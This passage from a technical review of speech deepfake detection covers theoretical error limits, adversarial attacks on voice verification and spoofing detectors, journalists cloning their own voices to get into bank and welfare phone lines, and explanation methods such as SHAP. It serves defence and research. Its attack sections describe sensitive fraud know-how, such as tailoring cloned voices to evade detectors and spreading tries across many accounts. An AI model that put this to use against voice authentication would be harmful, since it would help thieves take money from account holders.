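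Coverage debt is a sound warning about the worst case, but multiplying the settings greatly overstates how much data a developer needs for good average performance.

### When real and fake speech overlap

Coverage debt is a form of epistemic, or reducible, uncertainty, which more data could in principle remove. Aleatoric, or irreducible, uncertainty would remain even with unlimited data. For a spoofing detector, it arises when real and fake speech overlap, so that the same recording could plausibly have come from a person or a synthesiser. Berisha and colleagues expect this overlap to grow as synthesis improves and as noise and compression blur the remaining differences. They conclude that every detector has a minimum error rate above zero.

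Real speech can also become more like fake speech. King notes that legitimate internet calls may pass through a neural codec, and many recent synthesisers use such codecs to produce their output.

A simple model shows how overlap leads to errors. Suppose that a detector's scores follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) for genuine clips and another of the same width for fakes, with centres $d$ standard deviations apart. With the threshold halfway between the centres, both error rates are equal, so

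$$\text{EER} = \Phi(-d/2)$$

where $\Phi(x)$ is the share of a standard bell curve below $x$. At $d = 4$, the EER is about 2.3%. At $d = 2$, it is 15.9%.

This formula describes the overlap between one detector's scores for real and synthetic speech, which may be much larger than the overlap in the speech itself. For example, Hong and colleagues found that EER rose from 0.83% to 24.84% on unseen tools, which corresponds to a fall in $d$ from 4.8 to 1.4, but a detector with different training might separate the same clips well.

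### A limit for every detector

A limit that applies to all detectors has to compare the recordings themselves. Let $H$ be the distribution of genuine recordings and $M$ that of machine-made ones. Their total variation distance is

$$\mathrm{TV}(M,H) = \max_E \, \lvert P_M(E) - P_H(E) \rvert$$

where $E$ can be any set of recordings. The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap at all.

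Every detector with a fixed threshold in effect chooses such a set, namely the recordings it flags as fake. It catches a share $P_M(E)$ of the fakes and wrongly rejects a share $P_H(E)$ of the genuine clips. The difference between these shares cannot exceed the total variation distance, which gives

$$P_{\text{fa}} + P_{\text{miss}} \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}(M,H)$$

for the rates of fakes accepted and genuine clips rejected. At the equal-error threshold, each rate is therefore at least $(1 - \mathrm{TV})/2$. In the bell-curve model, if the scores capture all the evidence in the recordings, this is exactly $\Phi(-d/2)$.

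Agarwal and Varshney (2019), in *Limits of Deepfake Detection*, had already bounded detection errors for machine-made images by treating detection as a statistical test between two distributions. The best-known version concerns text. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, applied the limit at every threshold and derived a bound on the area under the curve (AUC):

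$$\text{AUC} \le \tfrac{1}{2} + \mathrm{TV} - \tfrac{\mathrm{TV}^2}{2}$$

The proof makes no assumptions about language, so the bound also applies to speech. The table gives the values for the bell-curve model:

| Separation $d$ | Total variation | Lowest possible EER | Bound on AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.95 | 2.3% | 0.999 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 6.7% | 0.99 |
| 2 | 0.68 | 15.9% | 0.95 |
| 1 | 0.38 | 30.9% | 0.81 |
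| 0 | 0 | 50% | 0.50 |

The AUC bound can be higher than any detector can reach. At $d = 2$, the bound is 0.95, but the best possible detector has an AUC of 0.92. Error rates are more useful to an operator. Sadasivan and colleagues consider a detector that catches 90% of fakes and wrongly flags 1% of genuine material. This is possible only if the total variation distance is at least 0.89, so even a small overlap between the two distributions can rule out a demanding target.

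Their conclusion that detection will become unreliable also assumes that better generators bring the two distributions closer together. They support this assumption with two experiments. In one, larger neural networks imitated an artificial language more closely. In the other, the estimated distance from human text shrank as model size increased across four versions of GPT-2, an early language model, but only after the researchers had reduced the vocabulary to five groups of words. They acknowledge that estimating the true distance for real text is extremely difficult.

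The total variation distance between real and fake speech is hard to estimate, since a four-second clip contains 64,600 numbers. Berisha and colleagues give no estimate, so their error floor could be 10% or one in a million. The floor is probably higher on the telephone than in a studio, because applying the same processing to real and fake speech can never increase the distance between them, and a narrowband line discards high frequencies that may hold useful evidence.

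### Longer recordings

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that the bound looks discouraging mainly because it concerns a single sample. If a detector can combine independent samples from the same source, the total variation (TV) distance between the distributions of the combined samples approaches 1 exponentially fast as samples are added. Detection is then possible unless the two original distributions are identical. The number of samples needed grows roughly as $1/\mathrm{TV}^2$, where TV is the single-sample distance, so halving that distance requires about four times as much material.

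In the bell-curve model, combining $n$ independent pieces of audio increases the separation from $d$ to $d\sqrt{n}$. Four pieces that would each give an EER of 15.9% alone would give 2.3% together. Chakraborty and colleagues found a similar effect with text, where a simple detector's AUC rose from 0.73 to 0.97 when it scored two passages together.

The 15 four-second pieces in a minute of speech are not independent, because they share a voice, a phone, a line and, if the call is fake, a cloning tool. Chakraborty and colleagues extend their result to dependent samples and find that detection then needs more samples. A detector that mistakes a customer's microphone for a sign of synthesis would probably repeat the error in all 15 pieces.

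A bank may not get a full minute of speech either, because a passphrase lasts only a few seconds and a fraudster can choose to say little. *Detecting AI-Generated Text* (2024), a review, suggests joining several short posts by the same author. A bank could combine calls in the same way, but one successful call may be enough to empty an account.

### How close current fakes are to the limit

No detector can have a lower error rate on a dataset than the best possible detector, so a low error rate limits how much real and fake speech can overlap there. An EER of 1.65%, as in the final test by Huang and colleagues, implies an average total variation distance of at least 0.97. If the near-perfect results that Singh and colleagues report for their company's detector hold up, speech from the three recent synthesisers they tested, Dia2, Maya1 and MeloTTS, is also far from overlapping completely with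 real speech. A high error rate does not show where the limit lies, because another detector might do better.

The total variation distance between genuine and fake recordings reflects every difference between them, including accidental ones. If all the genuine clips in a dataset began with a click and no fakes did, the distance would be 1 even if the synthesis were otherwise perfect. A low EER is evidence about the speech itself only if the researchers have removed such cues.

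Human listeners are a poor guide to the theoretical limit on detecting synthetic speech. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (2026), 1,768 participants judged speech from 138 systems and recognised 71.2% of the fakes, compared with 72.9% in earlier results. They did worst, at 61% to 66%, on commercial systems and those built on autoregressive language models. According to King, however, the best detectors mainly find low-level artefacts in the waveform, many of which people probably cannot hear. He also expects attackers to find it easier to mislead a detector than to produce speech natural enough to be undetectable. An operator could therefore suffer serious losses long before synthetic speech becomes undetectable.

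### Whether newer fakes are harder to detect

Berisha and colleagues argue that newer synthesisers remove the traces that detectors rely on, citing the sharp rise in errors on fakes from 2024. But the detectors they tested had not been trained on the new fakes, so the rise in errors does not show whether newer synthesisers leave no traces or only unfamiliar ones.

Müller and colleagues retrained their detectors and found that the 2021 deepfake track and In-the-Wild had almost no hardness, meaning error that remains after training on the new data. They contrast this with an image recognition experiment, in which hardness accounted for about 10 of the 15 percentage points of accuracy lost on a newer set of pictures. But the fakes in the two speech datasets are too old to show whether newer fakes also have little hardness.

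*AUDETER* (2025), which introduces a large test collection, also reports that detectors do notably worse on recent synthesisers, but attributes this to "increasing acoustic divergence". This suggests that newer fakes differ from the older ones in the training data, not that they have become indistinguishable from real speech. King observes that unfamiliar methods are hard to detect even when they don't produce high-quality speech. For example, the old MaryTTS program was the hardest attack for ASVspoof 5 entrants without pretraining.

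In the most recent study, *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems*, Shin, Jung and colleagues (2026) further trained part of the speech synthesiser F5-TTS to produce more realistic output, without using a spoofing detector. Existing detectors made more errors on the new speech, although its quality was comparable to before. Training a detector on the new output from one speech collection then reduced its EER on another from 19.42% to 7.46%. The updated synthesiser had lost some of the familiar traces but still left others that a detector could learn.

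These results suggest that difference from the training data is the main cause. Hardness may play a larger part than it did in older data, since some errors remained both after this retraining and after Chandra and colleagues retrained on deepfakes from 2024. But imperfect retraining could also explain these errors, and Shin and colleagues studied only one synthesiser.

An experiment to settle the dispute could follow these steps:

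1. Collect cloning tools released in each of several years. Have them all clone the same people reading the same sentences, and send the real and fake recordings through the same telephone lines.
2. For each year, train an "outdated" detector only on fakes from earlier years and an "updated" one that also learns from that year's fakes.
3. Test both on new speakers, using fakes from that year's tools.
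4. Repeat with more training data, larger detectors and longer clips.

If detectors that were not updated did worse each year while updated ones stayed accurate, newer fakes would be different but not harder to detect. If the updated detectors also did worse each year, the traces left by speech synthesis would be disappearing. An error rate that stopped falling despite more data, larger models and longer clips would suggest that no detector could do better, but it would not prove this, because a new detector might still find traces that all the others had missed.

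## Attacks on verification systems in the laboratory and in service

Fraudsters need only one fake that a particular bank's verifier and detector both accept, and they can keep looking for it. Security researchers call an attacker who adjusts to the defence "adaptive". Nearly all the error rates in the previous sections come from fakes that nobody had adjusted to the detector under test. Kassis and Hengartner (2021), in *Practical Attacks on Voice Spoofing Countermeasures*, call such fakes opportunistic because they come from tools built for other purposes, such as entertainment or helping people with disabilities.

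### From average error to worst case

A fraudster can choose the cloning tool that a detector handles worst. Suppose a detector accepts 1% of the fakes from each of nine tools and 31% of those from a tenth. A test with equal numbers of clips from all ten would give an average acceptance rate of 4%, but a fraudster who used only the tenth tool would get 31% of fakes accepted.

Repeated attempts widen the gap. If the system allows $n$ tries and each has an independent chance $p$ of success, the attacker gets in with probability

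$$1-(1-p)^n$$

The chance that at least one of three tries gets past the detector is about 12% at the average rate and 67% at the worst rate. The formula assumes a new clip for each try, because a detector that has rejected a recording will normally reject it again.

The worst case may be higher than 31%, because an attacker can also alter a fake to mislead the detector, as some contributors to ASVspoof 5 did. How well these adversarial changes work depends on what the attacker knows. Some studies assume the attacker has the model's parameters, some that the attacker sees a score after each try, and some that the attacker learns only whether the call passed.

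### Attackers who know the model

The earliest study of adversarial attacks on spoofing detectors assumed full knowledge of the parameters. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of Automatic Speaker Verification*, rebuilt three detectors modelled on entries to the 2019 ASVspoof contest and let the attacker change each clip up to a fixed limit. These are the EERs for the stronger of their two attacks:

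| Detector | No changes | Smallest limit | Middle limit | Largest limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCNN, 10 million parameters | 3.9% | 6.3% | 54.4% | 93.1% |
| LCNN, 0.5 million parameters | 6.2% | 17.4% | 73.6% | 89.8% |
| SENet, 0.5 million parameters | 6.1% | 13.9% | 62.7% | 87.2% |

At the largest limit on changes to the audio, the detectors got most decisions wrong. Five listeners could not hear the changes. When asked which of two clips matched a reference recording, they chose correctly 48.4% of the time, no better than guessing.

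Several of the same researchers then tested two defenses in *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks on Spoofing Countermeasures of ASV* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2020). The attacker again had the detector's parameters. The researchers either smoothed each input with a simple filter or trained the detector on attacked clips as well as ordinary ones. The table gives the share of clips that each detector classified correctly. VGG is another convolutional design, borrowed from image recognition.

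| Test clips | SENet | VGG |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 99.97% | 99.99% |
| Attacked | 48.3% | 37.1% |
| Attacked, best filter | 82.4% | 94.0% |
| Attacked, after training on attacked clips | 92.4% | 98.6% |
| Attacked, with both defences | 93.8% | 99.2% |

These apparently large gains came from a lenient test. The same attack method produced both the training and test clips, the speech came from cloning tools that the detectors had already been trained on, and the filter results assume an attacker who is unaware of the filter. Kassis and Hengartner cite research showing that training on attacked clips usually gives little protection against attacks made with a different algorithm.

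### Attackers who have only a stand-in

Banks do not publish their detectors' parameters, so a more realistic attacker has to prepare fakes against a home-made substitute and hope that they also fool the real system. Kassis and Hengartner's 2021 study tested this attack against a verifier and a detector together. The attacker had neither the target's parameters nor its training recordings, but did have the cloning algorithms used to make the fakes in that training data. The substitute always had a different detector design from the target and was trained on different speakers.

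They started from 20,000 fakes in the 2019 ASVspoof evaluation set. About 72% of these passed the verifier on its own, but no more than 3.9% passed the verifier and a detector. Kassis and Hengartner then modified the fakes with three methods at four strengths, and gave each clip one try:

| Detector in the target system | Unmodified fakes accepted | Modified fakes accepted, worst to best setting |
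|---|---|---|
| LCNN, full version | 1.5% | 1.1–34.1% |
| LCNN, reduced version | 3.9% | 5.0–73.5% |
| SENet | 3.6% | 26.4–93.6% |

The 93.57% in the abstract is the highest figure. An attacker who can't see the target's results doesn't know which setting is best, and against the full LCNN some settings did worse than submitting the fakes unmodified. The attacker's and target's verifiers also belonged to the same older family and differed mainly in size, which probably made the attack easier.

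To test the attack over phone calls, Kassis and Hengartner sent the clips between two distant servers with a codec that WhatsApp uses and 2% packet loss. The attack was weaker over this line, but the whole system still accepted 10.0% to 37.2% of the fakes with the strongest modification, depending on the verifier and detector, compared with 1.8% to 8.4% of the unmodified fakes.

Studies disagree on how easily attacks carry over from one detector to another. In 2019, Liu and colleagues found that clips prepared against one of their detectors also fooled the others, most easily when the designs were alike. When Kassis and Hengartner repeated that kind of attack, it hardly carried over at all. Its highest acceptance rate was 10.5%, compared with 8.1% for the same fakes without changes. One likely reason for the disagreement is that all three detectors in the 2019 study were trained on the same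 recordings.

### Three or six tries against the whole system

In *Breaking Security-Critical Voice Authentication* (2023), Kassis and Hengartner concluded that attacks prepared on stand-in detectors transfer too poorly to the target. They instead looked for cues that many detectors share and altered the fakes to remove or imitate them. The attacker learned only whether a call passed and could not practise on the target.

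Kassis and Hengartner attacked 14 detectors, five verifiers and two commercial speech recognition services, which checked that the caller had spoken the requested phrase. They listened to a few thousand fakes from the 2019 evaluation set and kept 474 that sounded good, made by 13 cloning algorithms. These fakes are therefore more dangerous than average, but a fraudster would also choose good ones.

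| Detector | Unmodified fakes accepted by the detector | Modified fakes accepted by the detector | Whole system, three tries | Whole system, six tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCG | 1.9% | 65.8% | 72–92% | 92–99% |
| AASIST | 2.3% | 24.9% | 30–51% | 51–76% |
| LCNN | 3.2% | 17.9% | 5–39% | 10–63% |
| RawGAT-ST | 3.2% | 12.0% | 9–28% | 17–48% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 1.9% | 11.6% | 9–24% | 16–43% |

The ranges in the last two columns cover the five verifiers. Tak and colleagues' wav2vec 2.0 detector resisted best when tested alone, but the modification still made it accept six times as many fakes.

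Kassis and Hengartner calculated the success rates for six tries and did not observe six attempts in a row. They measured how often a single clip passed both the verifier and the detector, multiplied that by the 86% average success against the speech recognisers, and applied the formula for independent tries. The 99% success rate after six tries that press coverage repeated comes from a weak detector with a single-try rate of about 57%. For wav2vec 2.0 combined with Amazon's verifier, the calculated rate after six tries is 16%, from a single-try rate of about 3%. If a detector that catches one clone tends to catch the next, the tries are not independent, and success after six tries would be lower than calculated.

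A 3% chance could still be worth an attacker's time. Limits on failed attempts apply to each account, so a fraudster who tried one clone on each of a thousand customers would expect about 30 successes without triggering any limit. The fraudster would need recordings of all those customers, which makes this more expensive than stealing passwords in bulk, but cloning tools need less and less speech.

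#### The phone line, the human reviewer and Amazon

The study also sent the 474 clips through real phone calls to Amazon Connect, a call-centre service, and tested the received recordings on the eight detectors that can process telephone audio. Seven of them accepted between 22% and 57% of the modified fakes, and wav2vec 2.0 accepted 6.0%. The phone line made some detectors worse even when the fakes were unmodified. AASIST accepted 2.3% of these as files and 8.7% by phone.

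Banks often keep recordings for disputes, so Kassis and Hengartner also asked 20 people whether pairs of clips came from the same speaker. The participants answered "different" for 18% of pairs of genuine recordings of one person, 30% of pairs with an unmodified fake and 50% of pairs with a modified one. The modifications that helped fakes fool the machine therefore also made them sound less like the victim. An alert reviewer might catch some of these fakes after the theft.

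Amazon's verifier, Voice ID, accepted 69% of the unmodified fakes and 65% of the modified ones. It had no spoofing detector at the time. Amazon added one after the researchers reported their findings, but the study did not test it. The University of Waterloo's press release *How secure are voice authentication systems really?* reports a 10% success rate for one four-second attack on Amazon Connect and over 40% within half a minute, which is consistent with about five independent tries at 10% each. It is unclear from the release whether a detector was running.

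### Attackers who can see the verifier's score

All these attackers began with a clone of the victim's voice. *Scores Know Bob's Voice* (Hwang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studies an attacker who has no recording of the victim and knows only that the person has enrolled. After each attempt, this attacker sees the verifier's similarity score. Some cloud verification services return such scores to the software that calls them, even if the user sees only "accepted" or "rejected".

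The attacks targeted five openly available English-language verifiers. Each was tested at a lenient threshold, the equal-error threshold, and at a strict one that minimises a detection cost.

| Tries with a visible score | Success, lenient threshold | Success, strict threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 50, then one final clip | 62–92% | 17–60% |
| About 300 (lenient) or 800 (strict) on average | 100% | 100% |

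An older method that worked directly on the sound also reached 100%, but it needed an average of 6,300 tries at the lenient threshold and 13,600 at the strict one. The more efficient attack had success rates of 71% and 88% against two Chinese-language verifiers after 50 tries at the lenient threshold, but only 4% and 17% at the strict one. The 100% figures for the English verifiers are based on 100 target recordings.

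Fifty tries is far more than a bank allows if it locks the account after three failures, and the attack also needs the verifier's scores. The study is most relevant to services that return scores and don't count attempts, and to verifiers that run on the user's own device. Hwang and colleagues tested their output only briefly on one spoofing detector, which flagged it less often than ordinary YourTTS speech, and they warn against reading this as a general weakness of detectors.

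### What secrecy protects

Keeping the detector's parameters private is worthwhile, since attacks with full access succeeded almost completely. But the 2021 and 2023 attacks worked without the parameters and still increased the acceptance of fakes, in many cases by a factor of five or more. Secrecy gives limited protection, and this seems to be more because different models learn the same cues than because a clip made for one model automatically fools another. A fake that lacks those cues can fool a detector the attacker has never seen.

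Shared training data probably explain much of this overlap. All 14 detectors in the 2023 study were trained on the 2019 ASVspoof training set, which has the shortcuts described earlier. A detector that a company trains on a wide mixture of recent fakes and its own calls may have different weaknesses. None of these studies tested such a detector, or any of the large post-trained models of 2025 and 2026, so current products could be more or less vulnerable than the reported success rates suggest.

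Hiding the scores and limiting the number of attempts have clearer effects. The 2026 attack cannot work without the scores. Allowing three attempts instead of six lowers the calculated success rate against wav2vec 2.0 from 16–43% to 9–24%, depending on the verifier. Neither measure helps much against a fake that passes on the first attempt.

Secrecy also hinders people who might find the flaws before criminals do. Hwang and colleagues report that by early 2025 the major providers had restricted or prohibited academic testing of their verification services. They applied for permission but did not get it, so they could not test any commercial product.

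### Journalists' tests of live services

Some of the evidence on deployed systems comes from reporters who cloned their own voices. In *How I Broke Into a Bank Account With an AI-Generated Voice*, published by Vice in February 2023, Cox describes using a clone of his voice on the automated phone line of Lloyds Bank in the UK. He made the clone by uploading about five minutes of his speech to ElevenLabs, a commercial cloning service. The line rejected the clone several times, but let him into his account after he adjusted the synthetic speech. According to the news site Futurism, he also had to enter his date of birth before playing the phrase "my voice is my password".

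In an article reproduced in the AI Incident Database, a public archive of incidents with AI systems, Cox reported that Lloyds' website described its Voice ID programme as safe. Rachel Tobac, head of the security firm SocialProof Security, recommended in the same article that organisations replace voice authentication with a more secure method such as multi-factor authentication.

A month later a Guardian journalist in Australia did the same with Centrelink, the country's welfare service. The journalist used a synthetic copy of their own voice and their customer reference number, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 523*. The Guardian's report, quoted in Slashdot's *AI Fools Voice Recognition Used To Verify Identity By Australian Tax Office* (2023), notes that people don't guard this number like a password and that it appears in letters from Centrelink and childcare centres. Callers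 can use the phone service to get details of benefit payments and order replacement concession cards.

Hank Jongen, a spokesman for Services Australia, which runs Centrelink, called voice recognition a "highly secure authentication method" in YourLifeChoices' *Major security threat in government voice recognition* and said staff apply further tests if they notice unusual circumstances. The agency declined to tell the Guardian whether it would change or remove the voice check.

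#### What one success shows

A single success proves that the complete system, in service and over a real phone line, could accept a clone made with a tool that anyone can buy. None of the laboratory studies showed this. The result is unsurprising, because clones from free tools passed Hong and colleagues' verifier in 43% to 83% of cases.

Cox's case does not establish a success rate. If he had succeeded on his fifth call, for example, the rate per call could plausibly be anywhere between 0.5% and 60%. Reporters whose clones fail are also less likely to publish, so the published cases overstate how easy it is to fool these systems with a cloned voice.

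The tests were easier than a real fraud in several ways. Both reporters could get clean recordings of the right voice and already knew the date of birth or reference number. A thief might have to rely on a noisy clip from social media and leaked personal details, although such details are not hard to find. The reporters could also fail without consequences. Cox's repeated failures evidently didn't lock him out for good, which matters because the laboratory results depend heavily on how many tries an attacker gets.

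The tests also do not show which part of the system failed. If Lloyds or Centrelink ran no spoofing detector in early 2023, the clones fooled only a speaker verifier, and the results are not evidence about detectors. If they did run one, it missed a commercial clone of a kind that was then new. Cloning tools and detectors have both changed since, so conclusions about the same services in 2026 would require new tests.

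### Deceiving a person and passing an automatic check

A large loss to a cloned voice is weak evidence about voice verification unless it is known who or what the voice deceived. When a fraudster calls an employee in a director's voice and persuades them to make a payment, the call may never go through a verifier or a detector. The employee compares the voice with a memory, usually under time pressure, and also responds to the story, the caller's apparent authority and the urgency. Better voice verification for customers would not have prevented such a loss, and the loss does not show that a verifier is weak.

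Deceiving a verifier and deceiving a person also require different fakes. Speech can pass a verifier without sounding like the customer. Kassis and Hengartner observe that earlier adversarial attacks on verifiers did not produce speech in the victim's voice, so they would not have fooled a person who knew the customer. Conversely, a cloned voice can convince a worried relative and still score below a bank's threshold.

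A fraud counts as evidence against an automatic check only if an investigation establishes three facts:

1. The verifier scored the call and accepted it as the customer.
2. The voice was synthetic, converted or replayed, not that of a live impostor whom the verifier happened to confuse with the customer.
3. The accepted voice was what opened the account, and a stolen PIN or an agent's decision to override the system was not.

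To attribute a successful attack to a failure of the spoofing detector, investigators also have to know that the detector was switched on and what score it gave. Victims and journalists seldom have access to this information, and banks have reasons not to publish it.

### The missing field data

None of these studies and press reports includes an operator's own error rates. To judge a system in service, an outsider would need to know how many genuine callers it refused, how many fakes it stopped and how many it let through, all at the threshold in use. Wrongful refusals are the easiest to count, because most genuine customers then prove their identity another way. Fakes that got through are much harder to count, so even an honest operator would probably publish too low a figure.

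An operator could get a better estimate by cloning the voices of consenting staff and calling its own live system. It would need to make many calls, because even if none of 100 clones got through, the true rate could still be as high as 3%, about the single-try rate calculated above for wav2vec 2.0 with Amazon's verifier. It would also need to repeat the test whenever a widely used cloning tool changes.

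Without such figures, people rely on competition results and advertising. Kassis and Hengartner assumed in 2021 that commercial systems resist ordinary fakes better than the detectors they had rebuilt, but they cite the 2019 ASVspoof contest for this. The vendor ID R&D has advertised its first place in an ASVspoof ranking. Kassis and Hengartner also quote an industry slogan, "No one else has a voice just like you", which may well be true of people, but a clone only has to be close enough to pass the system's threshold.

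## What explanation methods have found inside detectors

Engineers can look for the cues a spoofing detector relies on before a fraudster exploits them. The editing experiments described earlier test one suspected cue at a time, such as silence. Attribution methods don't require a suspected cue, because they score every part of a recording by how much it affected the detector's output. Engineers usually draw these scores as a heat map over the spectrogram, which shows how much energy a sound has at each frequency and moment.

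### Dividing a score between inputs

Much of this work uses SHAP (Shapley additive explanations), which divides a detector's output among the parts of the recording according to how much each contributed. It adapts a method from game theory for dividing a payoff fairly among players who earned it together.

Suppose a toy detector has two inputs, the silence around the speech and the speech itself, and a higher output means the clip seems more genuine.

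| Inputs present | Output |
|---|---|
| Neither | 0 |
| Silence only | 0.7 |
| Speech only | 0.2 |
| Both | 0.8 |

If we add the silence first, the output rises by 0.7. If we add it after the speech, the output rises from 0.2 to 0.8, an increase of 0.6. The Shapley value of silence is the average of the two increases, 0.65. Speech adds 0.2 when it is added first and 0.1 when it is added second, so its value is 0.15. The two values sum to the full output of 0.8, and silence accounts for about four-fifths of it. An engineer who saw this in a real detector would have good reason to trim the silence from some test clips and measure the error rate again.

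The general formula does the same for any number of inputs. Let $F$ be the set of all inputs and $f(S)$ the output when only the inputs in $S$ are present. The Shapley value of input $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

The bracketed term is what $i$ adds to a group $S$ that does not yet contain it. The fraction is the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With two inputs, the fraction is ½ whether $S$ is empty or contains the other input.

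Nobody can compute these values exactly for a real detector, because the calculation covers every subset of the inputs. Twenty inputs have more than a million subsets, and the spectrogram of a four-second clip can have about 250,000 points. A neural network also can't run with some of its inputs missing, so the strict definition requires training a new model for every subset.

### How DeepSHAP approximates the values

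DeepSHAP estimates the Shapley values of a finished network without retraining it:

1. Choose some background clips. A point in the spectrogram counts as "absent" when it has its average value in those clips.
2. Run the clip under study and the background clips through the network, and record how much the value of each unit differs between them.
3. Starting at the output, divide each unit's difference among the units that feed it, in proportion to how much each of them contributed.
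4. Repeat this layer by layer until every point in the spectrogram has a share.

The third step treats each unit as linear, which most units aren't. For example, a unit might compute $2a + b$ and output the result if it is positive and 0 otherwise. In the background clip, $a = 0$ and $b = -1$, so the output is 0. In the clip under study, $a = 1.5$ and $b = 0$, so the output is 3. The change in $a$ added 3 to the sum and the change in $b$ added 1, so DeepSHAP splits the output three to one, giving 2.25 to $a$ and 0.75 to $b$. The exact Shapley values are 2.5 and 0.5, because the change in $b$ has no effect unless $a$ has already changed. Such errors can build up over many layers.

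DeepSHAP also assumes that the inputs are independent of one another. Neighbouring points in a spectrogram often belong to the same vowel, so replacing one with its average while keeping the rest can produce a sound that no voice would make.

### The first heat maps of spoofing detectors

Ge, Patino and colleagues (2021), in *Explaining Deep Learning Models for Spoofing and Deepfake Detection*, believed they were the first to use SHAP on this task, and *A Survey on Speech Deepfake Detection* (2024) also describes their work as the first. They applied DeepSHAP to two detectors, using clips from the ASVspoof 2019 data. One detector, PC-DARTS, has about 100,000 parameters and a layout found by automatic search. The other, Res-TSSDNet, has a hand-designed layout and is nearly ten times as large.

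The raw heat maps were hard to read because only a few scattered points had large values. The researchers therefore averaged the values over frequency to show which moments mattered, or over time to show which frequencies mattered.

The detector PC-DARTS based its scores for two clips mainly on the stretches without speech. For one of those clips, a second detector, Res-TSSDNet, gave more weight to the speech. On a spoofed clip, Res-TSSDNet treated the signal around 0.5 kHz as evidence of genuine speech, but the signal at 0.6 kHz as much stronger evidence of fake speech. Ge and colleagues saw many such reversals and suggest that cloning tools reproduce some narrow frequency bands well and leave traces in others.

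The obvious next step after the PC-DARTS maps is to trim the silence and test again. The reversals could help an engineer design a front end that concentrates on the revealing bands, or identify which tool made a fake, but only if the pattern holds across many clips. The study doesn't establish that, because each plot covers one clip and Ge and colleagues chose their examples to show what the method can do. The 2024 survey nevertheless summarises the results as if they described the classifier's general behaviour.

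The choice of background clips also limits what these maps can explain. For each clip, Ge and colleagues used 20 background clips from the same class, either genuine speech or fakes from the same attack. DeepSHAP explains how a clip's score differs from the background's average score. If every fake from one attack has the same flaw, the background has it too, and the flaw largely drops out of the map. An operator would not know which attack had produced a suspicious call, so it could not choose the background this way.

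#### When another program removes the silence

Ge's 2024 thesis revisited the question with a larger version of PC-DARTS and a variant that works directly on the waveform. In the three clips he shows, the larger PC-DARTS relied mostly on the first half-second, before the speaker began. The waveform variant relied mainly on loud stretches of speech, mostly vowels.

This difference may explain why PC-DARTS did much worse than its waveform variant on A17, a voice conversion attack that many detectors of the time missed. PC-DARTS had an EER of 30.20% on A17, compared with 4.96% on the whole 2019 evaluation set. The waveform variant's EER was 1.77% overall and no higher than 4.96% on any attack. Ge hypothesizes that the traces of A17 lie in the speech, which PC-DARTS hardly uses. The two networks also differ in size and structure, so the maps support this explanation but don't prove it.

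Ge also points to a risk in deployment. Speech systems often include voice activity detection, which removes the parts of a recording without speech. A detector that depends on those parts would lose its evidence and might accept more fakes. Engineers should test a detector with the same trimming step it will have in service, and retrain it on trimmed clips if its error rate rises sharply.

### Traces left by individual tools

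The same group then tried to learn about the fakes instead of the detectors. Ge, Todisco and Evans (2022), in *Explainable deepfake and spoofing detection*, trained a separate pair of detectors for each of the six attacks in the 2019 training set. One of each pair worked on the waveform and the other on the spectrogram. The researchers examined 100 random clips per attack and kept only the 0.2% of points with the highest SHAP values. In a four-second waveform, that is 128 samples, or 8 milliseconds of sound in total. These are some of the traces they identified from the maps and by listening:

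| Attack | Waveform detector | Spectrogram detector |
|---|---|---|
| A01, neural synthesis | Vowels | Low frequencies, first half-second |
| A02, neural synthesis | One dominant vowel | Low frequencies, above 6 kHz, "s" sounds |
| A04, joined snippets of speech | Non-speech, quiet starts and ends of speech | Whole spectrum, unvoiced sounds, clicks |
| A06, voice conversion | Distorted, unnaturally fast sounds | Mostly below 3 kHz |

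The first half-second of A01 probably stands out because its clips start with less silence than genuine ones. A developer who saw this map could trim those clips or leave them out of the training set. The clicks in A04 seem more useful, and a developer might want to keep them as evidence, because A04 works by joining snippets of speech and the joins may cause the clicks.

For A06, the distorted sounds that the waveform detector picked out did not consistently match what the spectrogram detector used. Running both detectors on each call might catch more fakes than either alone. But the disagreement also shows that a heat map depends on the detector as well as the fake, and Ge and colleagues accept that they cannot fully separate the two effects. Their method compared each sample with a baseline of zero, so samples further from zero tend to score higher. Vowels are loud, so some of their prominence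 in the waveform maps probably comes from the method.

### Maps that people can listen to

A year before the first SHAP study, Halpern, Kelly and colleagues (2020) used Grad-CAM to make heat maps of spectrograms in *Residual networks for resisting noise*. Grad-CAM combines the feature maps in one of a network's layers according to how strongly each affects the output. They kept only the highlighted parts of the spectrogram, rebuilt the audio and listened to it. The detector's decisions seemed to depend on the buzziness and rhythm of the speech. However, rebuilding sound from part of a spectrogram can itself make speech buzzy, so an engineer should compare the result with audio rebuilt from the whole spectrogram.

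They also played 100 clips from near the decision boundary at the same time, so that listeners would notice acoustic oddities instead of words. For attack A19, this revealed a clearly audible noise. An engineer could then check whether the noise came from the cloning tool or from how the files were processed, and clean the dataset if processing had caused it.

Human ideas of naturalness were a poor guide to the detector's behaviour. An automatic rating system scored genuine speech at 3.02 out of 5 for naturalness on average, lower than nine of the 13 attacks. The three attacks that were hardest to detect had the lowest ratings, between 2.57 and 2.75. An operator therefore can't tell by ear which cloning tools are most likely to fool the detector.

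LIME, another attribution method, removes slices of time or frequency from the spectrogram and fits a simple weighted sum to the detector's responses. Ge and colleagues describe a study that applied LIME to replayed speech. That study and related ones found that stretches without speech can help separate genuine recordings from attacks.

### Which frequencies carry the evidence

A heat map estimates what would happen if part of the sound were missing. For frequencies, engineers can measure this directly by removing a band and scoring the clip again. Ge, Wang and Yamagishi (2026) did this in *What Do Deepfake Audio Detectors Hear?*, using recordings that mix speech with a background sound, or "event", either of which can be real or synthetic. They compared four detectors. Two have a simple classifier on top of XLS-R or Whisper. The other two use Qwen2-Audio, a large language model that accepts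 sound as well as text. One of these has a separate classifier, and the other answers "real" or "fake".

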